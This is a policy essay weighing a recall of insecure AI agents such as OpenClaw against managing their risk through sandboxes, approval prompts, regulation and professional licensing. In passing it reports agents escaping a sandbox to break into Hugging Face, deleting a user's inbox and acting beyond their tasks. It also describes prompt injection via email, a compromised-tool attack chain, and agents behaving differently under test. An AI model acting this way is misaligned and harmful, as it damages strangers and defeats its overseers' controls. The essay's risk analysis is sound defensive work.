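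Disclosure would not be enough for tests that could cause more harm than even a laboratory could pay for. A regulator would have to set conditions for these tests in advance, such as a sandbox that outsiders have checked and a person with authority to stop the test. The regulator would know less about the models than the laboratory does, so it would need access to the laboratory's results or independent experts to interpret them.

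## Whether to shut insecure agents down or manage the risk

Some critics think none of the conditions a regulator could now set are good enough to let insecure agents run, and want companies to take these agents out of use until they are fixed. Government agencies that advise deployers mostly tell them instead to limit what an agent can do and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### What counts as insecure

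Both sides need a definition of "insecure" that people can apply to a particular agent. If it means that prompt injection can mislead the agent, it covers every agent that reads outside text, including one that can only move mail between folders. The number of known flaws is no better a test, because it rises when more people look, and a program that nobody has examined may have fewer known flaws and be less secure. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from the Singapore government body, cites more than 400 recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, including over 100 rated high severity and more than ten rated critical, but developers had already fixed many of them.

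It is more useful to judge a deployment, meaning an agent together with its permissions, connections and data, than to judge the agent alone. A deployment is insecure if a foreseeable mistake, manipulation or overreach could cause serious harm, and no tested control outside the model would prevent or undo it. Serious harm includes injury, exposure of private records, permanent loss of important data, a break-in to someone else's system, and a financial loss that the victim can't easily absorb. An instruction in the prompt isn't a control, because the model may ignore it. A control is tested if someone has tried to get past it, for example by telling the agent to open a forbidden file, as IMDA recommends.

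On this definition, the same version of OpenClaw can be secure on one computer and insecure on another. The software is insecure as shipped if following the standard installation produces an insecure deployment. This happens when an owner connects OpenClaw to a mailbox on an everyday computer and keeps the default settings.

### Two proposals with different targets

On 10 October, the day after Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called for a temporary recall in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. He thinks nobody can trust the current agents and that, like cars with defective brakes, they should leave the market "until they can be fixed", but he doesn't say what would count as fixed.

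Marcus had asked for less at the end of August, when he said in an interview for PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that he wanted industry standards that could change over time, as in finance, where a firm that ignores best practice is in violation. By October he considered the White House's demand for disclosure far too weak. He quoted David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, as saying that the industry's internal controls were nowhere near what people expect of a nuclear power station. Robinson called himself a writer, not a scientist, but he was describing how OpenAI organised its safety work, which a writer on the staff could observe.

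Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents that write new code and run it. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into seventeen months later. They rank systems by how much the model controls, with fully autonomous agents at the top. In the simplest systems, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model picks between paths that a programmer has laid out, chooses how to use a tool, and decides which steps to take and when to stop.

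Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the benefits and risks that companies and researchers attribute to agents, and sorted them under fourteen values such as privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to people grow as the user gives up control, and found no clear benefit of full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Such a review can show why risk should rise with autonomy, but it can't measure how much.

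The two proposals would apply to different agents. Marcus's recall would cover a shopping agent that roams the web with a fixed set of tools, but Mitchell and colleagues would class it as semi-autonomous. The recall would not cover a coding agent with no internet connection, but that agent would be fully autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it writes and runs code. Their written definition adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", so they might accept a coding agent in a good sandbox.

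Together, the two works support the following argument, although neither sets it out in this form and neither says much about enforcement:

1. These agents expose people who never agreed to it to serious harm.
2. Nobody can at present fix the flaw that causes the harm.
3. Measures short of withdrawal leave too much risk.
4. Governments can enforce a withdrawal, and it would cost less than the harm it prevents.

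Therefore, companies and users should withdraw these agents until someone fixes them.

### Harm to people who never agreed

Marcus wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) that the leading laboratories are doing something dangerous "without public consent". His case doesn't depend on AI wiping out humanity, which he says doesn't worry him much. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the gym customer never agreed to lose a place to somebody's assistant.

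It is harder to show that serious harm is common. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus asks about the rest, a fair question that remains open.

Defenders of agents point out that people make mistakes too, and that nobody proposes taking system access away from administrators because they get tired. But even if agents made fewer mistakes per task, they might make more in total because they would handle more tasks. Suppose a clerk destroys a client's records once in 10,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 40,000. If the firm switches to the agent and goes from 10,000 tasks a year to 100,000, clients' records will be destroyed 2.5 times a year on average instead of once.

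The firm also gets ten times as much work done, and a defender could say that this is worth the extra losses. That depends on who benefits. Clients benefit if they pay less or get faster service, but a stranger whose server the agent breaks into gets nothing. Lack of consent is therefore a good objection to agents that can reach strangers, but a poor one to agents that can only damage their owners' property.

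### A flaw that nobody can fix yet

The evidence on prompt injection and overreach establishes the second premise for the model but not for the whole system, because a defence needn't be perfect if whatever gets past it can do little damage.

If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 100, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through, assuming each has an independent 1% chance. The owner may not care if the agent can only move mail between folders, but the filter is inadequate if the agent can send the owner's tax returns to a stranger.

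Mitchell and colleagues argue that as long as developers decide which code an agent can use, they can block some attacks in advance, for example by preventing the agent from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches the developers didn't foresee. The premise is therefore most convincing for agents that can't be confined without losing the freedom that makes them useful.

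The premise also weakens Marcus's claim that the recall would be temporary. If the flaw comes from how language models process text, a recall that lasts until someone fixes it has no foreseeable end. He could reply that an agent counts as fixed once its maker has limited what it can do. But regulators could then require those limits without recalling the agents first.

A recall might still make companies work faster, as the June order against Anthropic's models seems to have done. But that order concerned one specific weakness, and a company can't respond as quickly to a complaint that its agents lack common sense.

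### Approvals that nobody reads

Many proposals for safer agents rely on a person to approve risky actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence that people miss dangerous commands, since most prompts probably concern safe ones. But in an Anthropic test reported by the developer site Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

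Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the test to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts and advertises that customers get more done that way. Other researchers have found the same weakness in a milder form. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that people who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%. In an initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action.

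Approval prompts are often too frequent and too vague. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble between agents and their users' files, and in 105 of them user review was part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

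People who keep approving an agent's actions may not trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may instead approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. It recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

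Human oversight may still be useful despite this evidence. The same document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People seem to pay attention when a decision is rare and they can see what it is about. These figures fit Microsoft's argument for sending reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions.

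Automatic review is better than review by tired people, but the classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, about one in nine. Somebody has to read the logs, and an agent can finish its work before anyone does. The third premise is therefore right about approvals and logs. It is much weaker against hard limits, because if an agent has no permission to delete and no outside connection, nobody needs to approve a deletion or notice a leak in time.

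Hard limits take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Companies still seem to want automatic limits. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives, 80.2% rated safeguards that automatically block an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical.

### Recalling software that anyone can copy

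A government can make a provider switch off a model, as happened in June, but it can't recall every copy of OpenClaw or of the models people have downloaded. After a shutdown, developers in other countries could keep publishing new versions, and defenders would lose a tool that attackers still had.

A recall can do some good without reaching every copy. Most households would give up an agent if the simple installer disappeared and the big providers refused to serve it. A government could also exempt defenders. But the people who obey a recall tend to be the careful ones. If a recall removed 80% of installations, and those had caused only half the harm, users would lose 80% of the benefit while half the harm continued.

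Nobody can yet say whether the harm prevented by withdrawing insecure agents would outweigh the benefits lost. There is no reliable total for harm to outsiders, and the figures for benefits mostly come from companies with products to sell. For example, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its software for handling IT requests with its own agent. That figure excludes the cost of running the agent.

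A regulator who can impose limits should compare withdrawal with a limited agent, not an unlimited one. Suppose limits reduce an agent's value to its owner from $500 a year to $400, and reduce the expected harm to others from $800 to $200. Withdrawing the unlimited agent would produce a net gain of $300. Limiting it would gain $200 more than that, because the limited agent's value exceeds its expected harm by $200. Withdrawal would be better only if the remaining harm exceeded $400 or if nobody could enforce the limits.

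This calculation lets an owner's gain make up for a stranger's loss. Someone who takes consent seriously may reject that, at least unless the owner compensates the stranger. Others may think that no benefit to owners, even saving a great deal of office work, can justify breaking into a hospital's records.

### The case for managing the risk

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Agents do useful work.
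2. Deployers can find out what might go wrong and limit it.
3. They can make the remaining risk small enough to accept.
4. Whoever accepts that risk also bears it.

Therefore, deployers should be free to run agents within suitable limits.

Singapore has worked out this position in the most detail. Its minister for digital development announced a governance framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA has since revised it using comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

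Under the framework, a deployer first estimates how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Failures are worse when an agent can access sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions, and more likely when its tasks are complicated, it has more autonomy or it interacts with outside systems. The deployer then removes access to tools and data the task doesn't need, names the people responsible, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. Because human reviewers can become inattentive, it also advises companies to check how often their staff reject an action and how long they take to decide.

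For OpenClaw specifically, IMDA advises deployers to keep it off their main work or personal devices, give it its own accounts, withhold administrator rights, and avoid leaving it unsupervised for long periods. It also advises against using the standard version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. IMDA still concludes that the aim with autonomous agents "is not to avoid them" but to use them with clear limits.

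Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give stricter advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to consider first whether they could use a simpler solution or drop the task.

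The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs. A deployer should start an agent with little access, widen that access only as experience accumulates, and be able to return to an earlier state. Until security standards mature, the agencies favor "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

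Taken literally, this advice rules out broad system access. The agencies therefore disagree with Marcus more about who should stop dangerous agents than about which agents are too dangerous. He wants the government to do it, while the agencies leave it to each organisation and don't address households. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, although someone suing them for negligence could use it as evidence.

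### Whether deployers can do what the guidance requires

It is easy to accept that agents do useful work, since many people choose to run them. It is harder to tell whether that work needs the dangerous permissions. IMDA itself says that a fixed procedure suits some tasks better than an agent does.

Deployers differ in how well they can identify and limit the risk. IMDA suggests keeping passwords out of the agent's reach by having an intermediary service add them to each request. A bank can arrange that, but a family that installed OpenClaw to keep track of homework probably can't, and may not know that it should. Large organisations also struggle, because they may have thousands of agents to supervise.

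Permissions that were sensible at first can also become unsuitable. The cyber agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool then gains the purchasing agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. A deployer has to repeat the assessment whenever the agent or its surroundings change.

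The third premise, that the remaining risk can be small enough, is hard to establish because there are no reliable failure rates. Dayos tried to get round this by scoring each type of IT request on how bad a failure would be, whether it could be reversed and whether a human could realistically review the request. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

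This is a sensible way to divide the work, since a company that can reverse every failure needs to know less about how often its agent fails. But Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor will still know whatever he read in the account. Deployers should call an action reversible only if they can undo the harm it causes.

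### Accepting a risk that falls on someone else

IMDA says that some risk always remains and that organisations should decide whether it is "of a tolerable level". In its OpenClaw case study, it adds that accepting the risk of broader powers should be an intentional decision, not the result of overlooked settings. This is good advice for a person risking their own photographs, but it doesn't explain why an organisation may accept a risk on behalf of people outside it.

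The framework's own list of dangers includes an agent that leaks data to third parties or overloads their systems with requests. The deployer decides whether these risks are tolerable, but other people suffer most of the damage. After buying a sandbox, the bookkeeping firm could honestly call the remaining risk tolerable, because under negligence law its clients would bear the loss.

Businesses routinely impose risks on other people, and they would achieve very little if they had to ask everyone first. A restaurant doesn't get its neighbours' consent before it lights the oven, but fire regulations and the prospect of paying damages limit how much fire risk it can choose to impose on them. The fourth premise needs similar support from outside the framework.

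Liability can supply some of it, but only where victims can realistically sue and collect. A bookkeeping firm could also tell clients about its agent and let them refuse, but a deployer can't do this for strangers on the internet. The remaining way to protect strangers is to limit what the agent can reach, so that the deployer bears most of the risk it accepts.

The case for managing the risk is therefore sound when the deployer would suffer most of the harm, or would have to pay for it and could afford to. Otherwise, the deployer's willingness to accept the risk is a weak reason to keep the agent running, even after a careful risk assessment.

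### Three deployments

The two arguments give different results for a hobbyist's installation, a bank's agent and a laboratory's hacking test. The hobbyist runs OpenClaw with its default settings on the family computer, and other people can reach it over the internet. The bank's agent, like one IMDA describes at Bank of Singapore, reads tax returns and other documents and drafts a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. Suppose the bank also blocks all the agent's outgoing connections. The hacking test is the one OpenAI ran in July 2026, after the company had seen agents get out of their restrictions.

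| | Hobby installation | Bank's agent | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely outcome | Exposes or deletes the family's files, or attacks other computers | Produces a misleading memo | Breaks into real companies |
| Control outside the model | None | Fixed workflow, no outgoing connection, human review | A sandbox that had already failed |
| Who would suffer | The family, its contacts and strangers | The bank and its customers | Other companies and their users |
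| Insecure? | Yes | No, if the controls work | Yes |

Both arguments imply that the hobbyist should disconnect the agent. The risk reaches people who never agreed to it, and no control would contain it. The case for managing risk doesn't justify keeping the agent connected, because the hobbyist hasn't assessed the danger, has ignored most of IMDA's advice and probably couldn't pay for serious harm to a stranger. The two sides differ over when the agent could return. On the management view, it could be back the same afternoon, on a separate device with a sandbox and a mail token with narrow permissions. Marcus would presumably want it to stay off if it was still open-ended and online. Those safeguards seem enough here, as long as the hobbyist applies them.

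The bank's agent should keep running. It isn't open-ended or fully autonomous, so neither Marcus nor Mitchell and colleagues clearly object to it. A customer could plant an instruction in a document, but the agent can't send anything out or approve an account. The main danger is that a reviewer signs a plausible memo without checking it. Reviewing one memo is more like judging a plan than answering a stream of prompts, so there is some reason to expect reviewers to pay closer attention. The bank can also measure how often they make corrections. If the agent gets something wrong, the regulator and the customer know to hold the bank responsible.

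The hacking test is the most dangerous of the three, but OpenAI was running it internally, so a market recall wouldn't have stopped it. This is a serious weakness in Marcus's proposal. The disclosures that prompted his proposal also came mainly from Anthropic's testing and internal work, so taking agents away from customers wouldn't prevent many of the incidents he complains about. The proposal by Mitchell and colleagues fits these incidents better because it applies to development.

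Permanently ending hacking tests would go too far, though, because developers need them to learn what a model can do before other people use it. But managing the risk doesn't justify the July test, because the danger OpenAI accepted led to an intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI should have stopped when the sandbox first failed, and resumed only after someone without a stake in the schedule had checked the repair.

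### Stopping until someone shows that the agent is safe

Some people would block an agent until its developer has shown that it is safe, a middle course between a ban and letting deployers choose their own limits. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, repeats his longstanding proposal that independent scientific panels review AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. He argues that giving models internet access has made them fundamentally more dangerous, and that executives with large financial interests now decide what to release.

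This position has a clear advantage over a recall because it requires the developer to produce the evidence. Currently, outsiders have to show that an agent is dangerous, while the companies hold most of the records. The requirement also gives developers a reason to pay for tests they might otherwise skip.

It is hard to say what would show that an agent is secure. The cyber agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and that agents may behave differently when tested. Even without those problems, rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. An agent that just met that standard could still fail ten times in a day of 100,000 tasks. The results also may not hold against attackers,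 who don't choose tasks at random, and would become unreliable if the agent switched to a new model or downloaded a skill.

It is much easier to show that an agent lacks a permission than to show that it would use the permission safely. An inspector can check that a mail token doesn't allow deletion, and the result holds for any model the agent uses, as long as nobody changes the token. A requirement to show safety first would therefore allow narrow agents and keep out open-ended ones, perhaps for years. In practice it would be a limit on access, which a regulator could impose directly without examining every product.

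Giving the agent narrow permissions at first and more as evidence accumulates would avoid some of the delay. The cyber agencies also recommend this. Firms told the DRCF (2026), the forum of British regulators, that duties should increase with an agent's autonomy and suit the setting, instead of depending on whether a product counts as an agent. The DRCF itself mentions releasing capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time, because agents act faster than current procedures can review their actions.

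Learning from use works when early failures are small and somebody can repair them. An agent that misfiles letters for a month produces useful evidence and does little harm. An agent with access to a hospital's records could do irreparable damage on its first day, so its deployer should have to show beforehand that the controls work. Because patients would suffer the harm, the deployer shouldn't be the only judge of that evidence. It is better to stop agents that can seriously hurt outsiders until someone shows that their controls work, which an inspector can test.

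## Whether professional standards could do the work

A licensed professional, rather than a government official, could inspect an agent's controls. The law leaves much dangerous work to people who have passed an exam and can lose the right to practise, such as surgeons and structural engineers. Legislators could treat the deployment of agents with broad system access in the same way.

A full profession controls who may enter, has a code of conduct, and can discipline or expel members, and courts judge a member's care by what competent colleagues would have done. Medicine has all four features, while software engineering has a code of conduct but little of the other three.

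Professional standards are easy to confuse with other kinds of rules. A requirement to run agents in a sandbox, for example, could take any of these forms:

| Kind of rule | What it covers | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Professional standard | A person's conduct, whoever the employer is | A fine, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Technical standard | A design or procedure | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires compliance |
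| Product certification | A particular version of a product | The maker may lose the certificate |
| Company policy | The company's own staff | The employer may punish the breach or waive the rule |

A manager who tells an engineer to turn off the sandbox may have the power to change company policy, but not the engineer's professional duty.

### A code without a licence

The ACM, a large international society for computing professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018, and parts of it apply well to AI agents. Members should treat security as a primary consideration when they design systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess those risks frequently as the system evolves, "or it should not be deployed." A member whose managers ignore a serious danger may have to blow the whistle.

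On a strict reading, connecting an OpenClaw agent to a mailbox and a shell and then leaving it unattended violates the ACM's code. But the ACM can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working because writing or deploying software doesn't require membership.

The ACM had the chance to support a stronger measure, the licensing of software engineers. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license them, and its engineering board asked for help with an exam. An ACM panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted licences, and they said it was to assure public safety. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article explaining the ACM's decision, reports that the panel thought nobody knew how to do that. An engineer can check a building design against a building code, but programs had no equivalent, and no exam could establish that those who passed would write safe software. The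 ACM's council opposed licensing in May 1999. A year later it left a joint committee with another computing society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

Some of the panel disagreed. They expected states to license software engineers anyway and wanted the ACM to help do it well, and some of them hoped licensing would make the field mature. The majority feared that the ACM's involvement would make people think experts knew how to guarantee safety. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, Parnas (2002) argued that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft, so the usual reasons for licensing a profession applied to software engineering as much as to any other.

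A second ACM group, on safety-critical software, unanimously rejected licensing under the existing system for engineers. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, explain that nearly every state exempted engineers employed by companies, so the licence would have covered consultants but almost nobody who wrote safety-critical software. Candidates would also have had to learn fluid mechanics and thermodynamics for a general engineering exam. Examiners typically updated their exams every three years, which was too slow for computing, and in most states a licence lasted for life.

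Engineering societies helped create a national software engineering exam, which candidates first took in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings, or about 16 a year. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took the exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 it decided to end the software exam after April 2019.

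IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, said the general engineering exam put people off because many competent software engineers had backgrounds that didn't prepare them for it. An NCEES official told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. This history suggests that a voluntary qualification for deploying agents would attract few people unless employers, customers or insurers asked for it. It doesn't settle whether licensed engineers would have written safer software, since so few people needed the licence.

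### The tugs without radios

Without a licensed profession, courts still have to decide what careful deployment means, and they could look at what most deployers do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about two tugs without working radios, the court held that common practice doesn't settle the question, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available precautions.

In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. Neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver. Most tug companies left it to captains to bring their own.

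The tugs' owner could therefore argue that it had followed the trade's normal practice. Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the formula for reasonable care, rejected this defence. He agreed that common practice is usually reasonable, but said a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new devices. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The owner was liable because a receiver was cheap and would have kept the tugs in harbour.

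By the same reasoning, if nine in ten bookkeeping firms ran their agents without a sandbox, all nine could be negligent. The fact that OpenClaw comes with the sandbox off wouldn't be a complete defence either. Deployers have hardly had time to develop common practices, so a court would probably rely more on expert witnesses and official guidance about which precautions were available. However, the ruling only requires precautions that exist, so a court can expect a firm to use a sandbox or a mail token with narrow permissions, but not a model that is immune to prompt injection.

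Case law also develops slowly. Hand ruled four years after the barges sank, whereas OpenClaw went from its first release to version 2.0 in nine months.

Turning deployment into a licensed profession could weaken the protection that *The T.J. Hooper* gives victims. In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally accepted the medical profession's own practice as the standard of care. A rare exception was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which two eye specialists had not given a young woman a simple test for glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40. The Supreme Court of Washington State still found the doctors negligent, citing Hand, because the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. Few other courts followed it. If courts deferred to licensed agent engineers in the same way, and most of those engineers left sandboxes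 off, an engineer sued for doing so could cite common practice as a defence, even if that practice was careless.

Knight and Leveson feared that licensing software engineers would leave juries and insurers to decide what good engineering was. In 2002, American courts were refusing to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. A licence would have removed that protection, and malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. This objection is weaker for agents, because engineers themselves haven't agreed on good practice, and it would be useful for an insurer to require separate backups.

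### What NIST has produced

The main American effort to write standards for agents, which NIST launched in February 2026, covers the technology but not who is qualified to deploy it. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, work on protocols that let different agents interact, and research into security and how agents prove their identity.

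Much of the work since then has been preparatory. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security practices need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common request, from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agents' identity and authorisation. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report that defines terms for attacks on agents, and it is accepting comments until 18 December.

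NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) comes closer to practical instructions. It recommends ten voluntary practices, including checking and strengthening an agent's containment before restarting it after an incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

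Voluntary standards can become hard to ignore. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work to influence what government buyers require and how supervisors treat financial firms.

The NIST centre that runs the initiative is small, however, and critics doubt its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry.

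### Professions that already use agents

Accountants and lawyers already have codes and disciplinary bodies, and they handle the kind of records that an agent can leak. In April 2026, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) published *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?*, a commentary that doesn't bind anyone. It lists seven areas of risk, including excessive permissions and split accountability, from a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators. It also says that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible.

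The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applies lawyers' duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI, but it was issued in July 2024, before agents like OpenClaw existed. Li, an actuary, has written an article on the difficulty of insuring agents, but it is not a standard of practice.

Professional bodies may not need special rules for agents to discipline members who deploy them carelessly. Chartered accountants, for example, already have a duty to keep clients' information confidential. If a chartered accountant who owns a bookkeeping firm lets an agent expose clients' records, their institute can discipline them even if no client can prove a financial loss. Professional discipline can therefore deal with some carelessness that wouldn't lead to a lawsuit. But it only works where the deployer belongs to a profession, and it doesn't compensate anyone.

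### Expertise, speed and the duty to refuse

Supporters of professional standards can argue that a qualified engineer would judge a deployment better than a general rule could. The engineer could notice that an agent needs access to only one folder, that its backups are on the same account, or that a supposedly isolated machine is still connected to the outside.

Professional bodies can revise their guidance without waiting for legislation, although licensing has been slow. The societies behind the American software engineering exam began campaigning for licences in 2007, and the first candidates took the exam in 2013. A question about a particular agent framework could be out of date before candidates got their results. Entry requirements would therefore have to test lasting principles such as least privilege, while the professional body kept more specific advice up to date.

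The most distinctive advantage is a personal duty to refuse unsafe work. An employee who objects to an unsafe deployment when a deadline is near usually has only their own opinion to argue with. A licensed engineer could reply that signing off would put their licence at risk, and that any licensed replacement would face the same risk. If OpenAI had needed a licensed engineer's signature to resume its cybersecurity tests in July, the engineer would have had a strong reason to inspect the sandbox first.

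A duty to refuse does little good if the employer can proceed anyway. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company approved the launch. Licensing would help only if an agent couldn't be deployed without a licence holder's signature and the law protected licence holders who refused to sign.

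Professions also tend to protect their own members. Disciplinary panels often consist largely of colleagues, who may sympathise with a mistake they could have made themselves. Existing members can also gain from strict entry rules, because scarcity lets them charge more. A 2015 White House review found that occupational licensing often raised prices, while most research found no improvement in quality. The ACM's article also raised the suspicion that engineering bodies saw software engineers as a new source of fees.

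### Deployers who belong to no profession

Many people who run agents are amateurs, and no professional body could discipline them. An OpenClaw maintainer warned people who couldn't use a command line against running the software. That was in effect an entry requirement, but nobody enforces it, and version 2.0 made it easier to ignore.

Command-line skill is also a weak test of competence. Someone can know all the commands and still not realise that an email can hijack an agent. The twenty participants in the *Agents of Chaos* trial were AI researchers, yet Shapira and colleagues call the configuration of their agents "a messy, failure-prone process". The researchers had to install missing software by hand, and they often needed a separate coding agent to fix problems they couldn't resolve by talking to the original one. Summer Yue, whose agent mass-deleted her inbox, worked professionally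 on AI safety.

Knight and Leveson had trouble deciding who should need a licence to practise software engineering, and asked whether using a spreadsheet or designing a website counts. Agents make this even harder to decide. A parent who asks an agent in plain English to write and schedule a script has produced working software, but few people would want to require the parent to pass a licensing exam.

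### A signature, a certificate or a safer default

Every deployment with broad system access could require sign-off from a licensed person. When engineers submit building plans to an American state, only the person who authorises the design needs a licence, however many others worked on it. Sign-off for agents could work the same way, so a company wouldn't need to license all its programmers.

The ACM's 1999 objection still applies if the signature means the agent will behave safely, so the signature should cover only what an engineer can test, such as the agent's permissions, backups and network connections. It would have to lapse whenever someone changed those controls or added an unreviewed skill. Li cites a review of ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, that had found 341 malicious exploits by February 2026. These exploits had compromised more than 9,000 installations.

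The workload would depend on how many agents need a signature. If a company has 3,000 agents and each needs a four-hour review every three months, the reviews would take 48,000 hours a year, enough work for about 28 full-time engineers. If only 5% of the agents have broad access, reviewing just those would take 2,400 hours a year, less than two engineers' work. Limiting reviews to agents with broad access would also give companies a reason to reduce their agents' permissions, since fewer agents would then need a review.

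Someone also has to stop a deployment that lacks a signature. A building authority can refuse a permit, but nobody issues permits for running an agent. A bank's supervisor, an insurer or a large customer could insist on a signature, so a signature requirement suits companies that answer to one of these. It should also cover a laboratory's internal tests, where the engineer who signs shouldn't report to whoever sets the schedule.

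An operator's certificate would require anyone who wanted to give an agent shell access to first take a short course on permissions, backups and prompt injection. Employers could use it to control which staff may build agents, particularly in companies where people without technical training already do so. It would do little for households, because anyone can download the software without a certificate. Employers might also treat the certificate as proof that an agent is safe, although passing a course doesn't make a model harder to mislead.

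Safer defaults would reduce the competence owners need. If OpenClaw ran its sandbox and blocked unlisted network connections unless the owner chose otherwise, a beginner would get much of the protection that an expert would set up. If every owner posed the same risk, and a course or a safe default each cut that risk in half, a course taken by 5% of owners would reduce total harm by 2.5%, while a default left on by 80% would reduce it by 40%.

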